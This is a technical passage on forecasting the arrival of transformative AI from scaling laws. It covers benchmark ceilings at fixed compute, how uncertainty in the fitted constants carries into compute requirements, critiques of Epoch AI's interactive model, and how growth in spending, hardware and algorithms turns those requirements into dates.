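| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 83% | some movement |
| BBH | varied hard tasks | 70% | stable |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge | 56% | stable |
| MATH Level 5 | competition mathematics | 54% | keeps rising |
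| MuSR | multi-step reasoning | 54% | stable |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42% | stable |

"Stable" means that the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. This test is looser than it sounds, because it allows up to twice as many models above the boundary as intended. Zhang and colleagues also compared periods only over the range of compute that both covered, so their results show that the boundary holds over time but not that it extrapolates to larger models.

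The boundary's movement in mathematics fits the post-training results. Models straight from pretraining were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following, which leaves more room for better post-training to raise those scores without more pretraining compute. A curve fitted to mathematics scores from 2024 would therefore have underpredicted the scores of newer models of the same size.

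The scores in *Hinted Scaling Laws* show how large the differences can be. The second test in the table is a text-only subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

| Model | AIME | Humanity's Last Exam subset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 68.1% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.3% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.1% | 10.6% |

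Qwen3 8B scores five times as high on AIME as Qwen2.5 32B, a model four times its size. The two generations differ in pretraining data as well as later training, so we can't attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning. The three small models score almost the same on the expert questions, which suggests the gains in mathematics did not spread evenly to other subjects.

Qwen3 models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so part of their advantage comes from compute used at inference. Repeated attempts similarly raise the chance of success without changing the model's loss. A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100. The extra attempts are most useful when the answers can be checked, as code can be with a test suite.

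Krajewski and colleagues extended their direct law to cover this, with a score that depends on training compute C and the number of attempts k:

ln(−ln S) = c₀ + c₁ ln C + c₂ ln k + c₃ ln C · ln k

The last term lets extra attempts help a larger model more than a smaller one, as they did on HumanEval. On held-out combinations of compute and attempts, the formula was off by 2.8 points on average. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that pass rates improved faster with training compute when models had more attempts. On GSM8K, the exponent rose from 0.12 for one attempt to 0.38 for 10,000. A forecast for one attempt can therefore be far too low for a user who makes thousands, even if the predicted loss is correct.

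## Turning a capability threshold into a compute requirement and a date

After choosing a target loss, a forecaster finds the compute at which the scaling law reaches that loss, then the year in which a developer could afford that much compute. Because the law's five constants are uncertain, the compute estimate should be a distribution, and its width depends heavily on how the forecaster samples the constants.

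### From sets of constants to a compute requirement

On the compute-optimal frontier, the parameter term makes up β/(α+β) of the reducible loss and the data term makes up α/(α+β). A target reducible loss of R nats therefore fixes both terms. Solving one for N and the other for D gives the required compute:

C = 6 · [A(α+β)/(βR)]^(1/α) · [B(α+β)/(αR)]^(1/β)

The factor containing A is the model size, and the factor containing B is the number of tokens.

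To include the uncertainty in the constants, the forecaster refits the law to many bootstrap samples and puts the constants from each refit into this formula as a set. Besiroglu and colleagues ran 4,000 refits to calculate a covariance matrix, which records how the errors in ln A, ln B, ln E, α and β vary together. Using the refits themselves is better than drawing from a normal distribution with that covariance, because the region of constants that fit well is curved.

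If the target is a total loss T, then R = T − E, and any draw with E above T never reaches the target. For example, the Besiroglu refit predicts a loss of 1.845 nats at 10^28 FLOP. If that loss is the target and E has a standard error of 0.03, about 18 percent of draws have E above T. These draws require infinite compute, which makes the average requirement infinite too. The forecaster should instead report the median, some other percentiles and the share of draws that never reach the target, because dropping those draws would make the forecast too optimistic.

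### Independent draws in Epoch AI's model

Epoch AI's interactive model draws A, B, α and β separately, with a standard deviation of 25 for each coefficient and 0.05 for each exponent. At 70 billion parameters, shifting α by 0.05 changes the parameter term, A/N^α, by a factor of (7 × 10^10)^0.05, or about 3.5.

The table starts from the original Hoffmann constants and changes one exponent at a time by 0.05. The last column gives the compute needed to reach a reducible loss of 0.0157 nats, the Direct Approach's target for a scientific paper with a slowdown of 50.

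| Change | Predicted loss for Chinchilla | FLOP required |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.921 | 1.7 × 10^31 |
| α lower by 0.05 | 2.133 | 4.4 × 10^33 |
| α higher by 0.05 | 1.860 | 2.6 × 10^29 |
| β lower by 0.05 | 2.355 | 5.2 × 10^34 |
| β higher by 0.05 | 1.814 | 5.8 × 10^28 |

The two changes to β alone produce compute requirements that differ almost a millionfold. But researchers already have evidence against these altered laws. The lower α, for example, raises the predicted loss of a 10-billion-parameter model by 0.36 nats. That size is within the range of the Chinchilla runs, where the fitted law's errors are far smaller. If all four constants vary independently, only about 6 percent of draws give a predicted loss for Chinchilla within 1 percent of the central law's.

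Epoch AI adjusts its compute distribution for one observation, that transformative AI had not arrived by 2023. Barnett and Besiroglu explain that simply cutting off the distribution at the largest training run so far would not work, because if 10^25 FLOP was not enough, 1.1 × 10^25 probably isn't either. The probability should therefore rise gradually above the cut-off. They treat the arrival of transformative AI as a random event whose yearly rate grows with the size of training runs, and update that rate on the years that passed without it. The interactive model uses eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25. Epoch AI could also have checked the model's draws against the measured losses of trained models, which are much more informative about the scaling law's constants.

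### What joint draws change

If A stays fixed while α varies, every draw gives the same value for the parameter term A/N^α at N = 1, a one-parameter model, and the values diverge as N grows. They already differ widely at a billion parameters, where there are real data. In a bootstrap refit, A changes with α so that the law still fits the data. The draws then give similar values around a billion parameters and diverge only beyond that.

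This greatly reduces the uncertainty in the compute requirement. With A fixed, a small error Δα changes ln C by about Δα·(ln N)/α. If A instead changes with α so that A/N^α stays correct at some model size N₀ within the data, the factor ln N is replaced by ln(N/N₀). The same holds for β, B and D. The table gives approximate standard deviations of the compute requirement, in orders of magnitude, for the 0.0157-nat target. In the adjusted draws, A and B change with α and β so that the two terms stay fixed at 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens.

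| Constants and their uncertainty | Independent draws | A and B adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Original constants, 0.05 for each exponent | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Besiroglu constants and standard errors | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The adjusted figures are slightly too low because they ignore E. A higher E goes with higher values of both exponents, which both lower the compute requirement. Among the three near-optimal laws compared earlier, changing E by four standard errors changed the requirement 150-fold, or about half an order of magnitude per standard error. Joint draws from the Besiroglu refits would probably have a standard deviation close to half an order of magnitude, about a seventh of the standard deviation from Epoch AI's independent draws.

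The interactive model has two smaller problems. Its description lists A as 306, whereas the value in the Hoffmann paper is 406.4. This may be a misprint, but using 306 in the simulation would more than halve the compute requirement. The second problem is the model's 5/7 rescaling towards 10^25 FLOP. Knowing that the estimates are too high justifies lowering them but not narrowing their distribution, and the rescaling does both, so a 70-fold gap between two estimates shrinks to 21-fold.

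### Investment, hardware and algorithms

To get a date, Epoch AI simulates many possible futures. Each simulation draws a compute requirement and growth rates for the three components of effective compute:

- **Spending on the largest training run** starts at $61 million in 2023 and grows by 146 to 246 percent a year (an 80 percent interval). Growth slows as spending approaches a limit, between 0.0137 and 1.46 percent of gross world product.
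- **Computation per dollar** starts at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP. It follows a projection of the speed of leading graphics processors, with an extra gain of up to 250-fold from specialised chips. Processors stay in use longer when new ones improve more slowly.
- **Algorithmic efficiency** grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude, or 2.5-fold, a year, with an 80 percent interval from 0.244 to 0.775. These figures come from computer vision, so the model multiplies them by an uncertain factor for other kinds of AI. It also sets a limit on the total gain.

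The spending figures look odd next to the historical growth of 26 to 151 percent a year that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI may have meant that each year's spending is 1.46 to 2.46 times the previous year's, which would fit the historical range.

The model's median date for transformative AI is 2029, with a 10 percent chance by 2025 and a 90 percent chance by 2084. The probability is 57 percent by 2030 and 85 percent by 2050, but only 91 percent by 2100. The long tail comes from the limits on spending and algorithms. If a simulation has not reached its compute requirement by the time growth slows, reaching it through world economic growth and better hardware may take decades.

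The median was 2036 until October 2023, when Epoch AI raised its ranges for spending growth and algorithmic progress. It raised the spending range because it had decided that the trend for all significant training runs was a better guide than the trend for the largest ones. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute had already tested the earlier version with inputs from a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose 169 participants included experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records).

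| Source of inputs | Yearly growth in spending | Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude a year) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from October 2023 | 146% to 246% | 0.24 to 0.78 | 2029 |
| Epoch AI, earlier | 34% to 91% | 0.21 to 0.65 | 2036 |
| Tournament experts | 5.7% to 19.5% | 0.15 to 0.23 | 2052 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 6.4% to 11% | 0.09 to 0.20 | 2065 |

Spending growth accounted for most of the difference between Epoch AI's results and the tournament's, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The scaling law was the same in every version, so these inputs alone moved the median by up to 36 years.

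The tournament participants' direct forecasts of transformative AI by 2070 were much lower than the model's estimates from their own inputs. The superforecasters' inputs produced a 53 percent chance, but when asked directly they put it at 3.75 percent. For the experts, the two figures were 65 and 16 percent. The survey required world output to rise more than 15 percent above its previous peak in a single year, which is a stricter test than training an AI system capable of causing such growth. This difference probably explains some of the gap, but the participants may also have doubted that reaching the compute threshold would be enough.

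The equations in the model's appendix still use the older growth rates, so they will not reproduce the 2029 median. The equation for specialised hardware, as printed, also takes the larger of two values, but imposing a limit requires the smaller.

### Converting compute into years

If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a gap of a factor F between two compute requirements becomes

years = log F / log g

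Epoch AI's 2023 inputs are out of date, so this conversion needs newer growth rates. Its *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates algorithmic progress at sixfold per year, with a range from 1 to 50. Counting only the models with the most efficient algorithms at each date raises the estimate to ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40.

Physical compute per training run seems to be growing more slowly. The largest run in early 2023 used about 10^25 FLOP. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26, which is less than a tenfold increase in over three years, or roughly twofold a year at most. The largest Claude models may have used more. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. The developer would still need a great deal of compute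 for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A forecaster should therefore include a case in which individual runs stop growing.

The table converts the 70-fold gap between the requirements from the original and the Besiroglu constants, along with a millionfold gap for comparison.

| Physical compute per run | Algorithmic gain per year | Effective growth per year | 70-fold gap | Millionfold gap |
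|---|---|---|---|---|
| doubles yearly | none | 2-fold | 6.1 years | 20 years |
| flat | 3-fold | 3-fold | 3.9 years | 13 years |
| flat | 6-fold | 6-fold | 2.4 years | 7.7 years |
| doubles yearly | 6-fold | 12-fold | 1.7 years | 5.6 years |
| doubles yearly | 60-fold | 120-fold | 0.9 years | 2.9 years |

The last row uses the top of MIRI's range. That value includes gains from later training stages, so it probably overstates how quickly developers can reach a target defined by pretraining loss.

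Faster growth makes the date less sensitive to the constants, but the date remains sensitive to the growth rate, which affects both how far a given run falls short and how quickly the gap closes. With sixfold annual algorithmic progress since 2022, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is still about 130-fold short of the requirement from the original constants, and closing the gap takes 2.7 years if physical compute stays flat. With threefold annual progress, the same run is 2,100-fold short, and closing the gap takes seven years.

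The growth rate is not constant either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, using losses that OpenAI measured on text from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, the plausible range for this speedup is 4 to 10 times, and a general capability index did not speed up as much.

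If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a fixed scaling law implies that loss falls by roughly γ(L − E) ln g a year. If effective compute had been growing threefold a year, a sevenfold faster fall would imply growth of 3^7, or about 2,200-fold, a year. It is much more likely that something else changed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which suggests that OpenAI got most of its progress from training after pretraining. He also mentions concerns about a change of tokeniser and the small amount of test text.

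Anthropic's released models show no such acceleration. By Anthropic's own measure, reported by 机器之心, their loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in June 2024, or about 0.027 a year. It fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.237 at the release of Claude Fable 5.2 that autumn, or roughly 0.02 to 0.03 a year. Anthropic's unreleased models have improved faster, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November. Extrapolating OpenAI's recent trend would therefore give much earlier dates than extrapolating the trend in Anthropic's released models.

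### Why a law describes one year's methods

The idea of effective compute assumes that a better algorithm is equivalent to multiplying compute by a fixed factor m. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this as shifting the curve of capability against compute to the left. On the frontier L = E + K·C^(−γ), the new method has the law

L = E + K·(mC)^(−γ)

K falls by a factor of m^γ, while γ and E stay the same. A forecaster can then still apply a law fitted in 2022 to later models, as long as they convert those models' compute into its 2022 equivalent.

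But new methods can also change the exponents. Algorithms became an estimated 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed important innovations one at a time in small training runs and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Some innovations evidently help much more at large scale. According to the team's figures, as given in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older LSTM network at 10^15 FLOP and 28 times as efficient at 10^17.

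If E is the same for both designs, the efficiency gain m grows with compute as C^(γ_new/γ_old − 1). A rise in m from 6 to 28 over a hundredfold increase in compute means the transformer's γ is about a third larger than the LSTM's. A scaling law fitted to LSTMs would have been wrong about transformers, and increasingly so at larger scales.

Over a long extrapolation, even a small change in γ can greatly change the compute estimate. Suppose a new method matches the loss the Besiroglu law predicts at 10^21 FLOP but has a γ 10 percent higher. Developers testing it at that scale would see no benefit. Yet the compute required for a reducible loss of 0.0157 nats would fall from 2.4 × 10^29 to 4.1 × 10^28 FLOP. This almost sixfold reduction equals about a year of algorithmic progress at Epoch AI's central rate. A change in the training text or context length could also change E, which would make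 a target stated as a total loss easier or harder to reach.

The sixfold estimate depends on an assumption of this kind. Epoch AI models capability as k ln C + b, where k is the gain from compute and b measures the quality of the algorithms. It estimates k from three families of Llama models and assumes k never changes. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and the average k is 0.168, so the yearly efficiency gain is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Using k from the Llama 2 family alone gives about 4, and from Llama 3.1 about 20. Epoch AI acknowledges that algorithms may improve k as well, in which case no single rate of progress applies at all scales.

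Developers' measures of progress can also mix the effects of algorithms and scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods appear about three times as efficient. But at 10^25 FLOP, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient. The higher figure is right for a forecast in which training runs keep growing, and the lower one is right if they stop growing.

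Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that compute has grown at a constant rate since 2019 but may not keep doing so until 2030. A slowdown could also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. The paper's forecasts include this effect. A forecast with flat physical compute and an unchanged sixfold algorithmic gain may therefore be too optimistic.

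### The largest sources of uncertainty

For the Direct Approach, the choice of target matters much more than the fitted constants do. The table uses the Besiroglu γ and Epoch AI's distributions for the length of text and the slowdown factor.

| Source of uncertainty | Orders of magnitude | Years at 3-fold growth | Years at 12-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of text that must pass as human (one standard deviation) | 4.5 | 9.4 | 4.1 |
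| Judges' slowdown factor (one standard deviation) | 4.0 | 8.3 | 3.7 |
| Algorithmic progress of 3-fold or 9-fold a year since 2022 (difference) | 1.9 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Original or Besiroglu constants (difference) | 1.8 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Besiroglu constants, drawn jointly (one standard deviation) | about 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The row for algorithmic progress includes only its effect on how close developers are to the threshold today. The rate of progress also determines how quickly they reach it, so its full effect on the date is larger. Growth in spending could affect the date as much, as the tournament inputs showed.

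The low ranking of the constants depends on the additive law being right and on E being the entropy of the text. If either assumption is wrong, the error could easily exceed half an order of magnitude, and a bootstrap would not detect it. The ranking also depends on the target. For a forecast of only when pretraining will reach a given reducible loss, the text length and the slowdown factor don't matter, and the rate of algorithmic progress becomes the largest uncertainty in the table.
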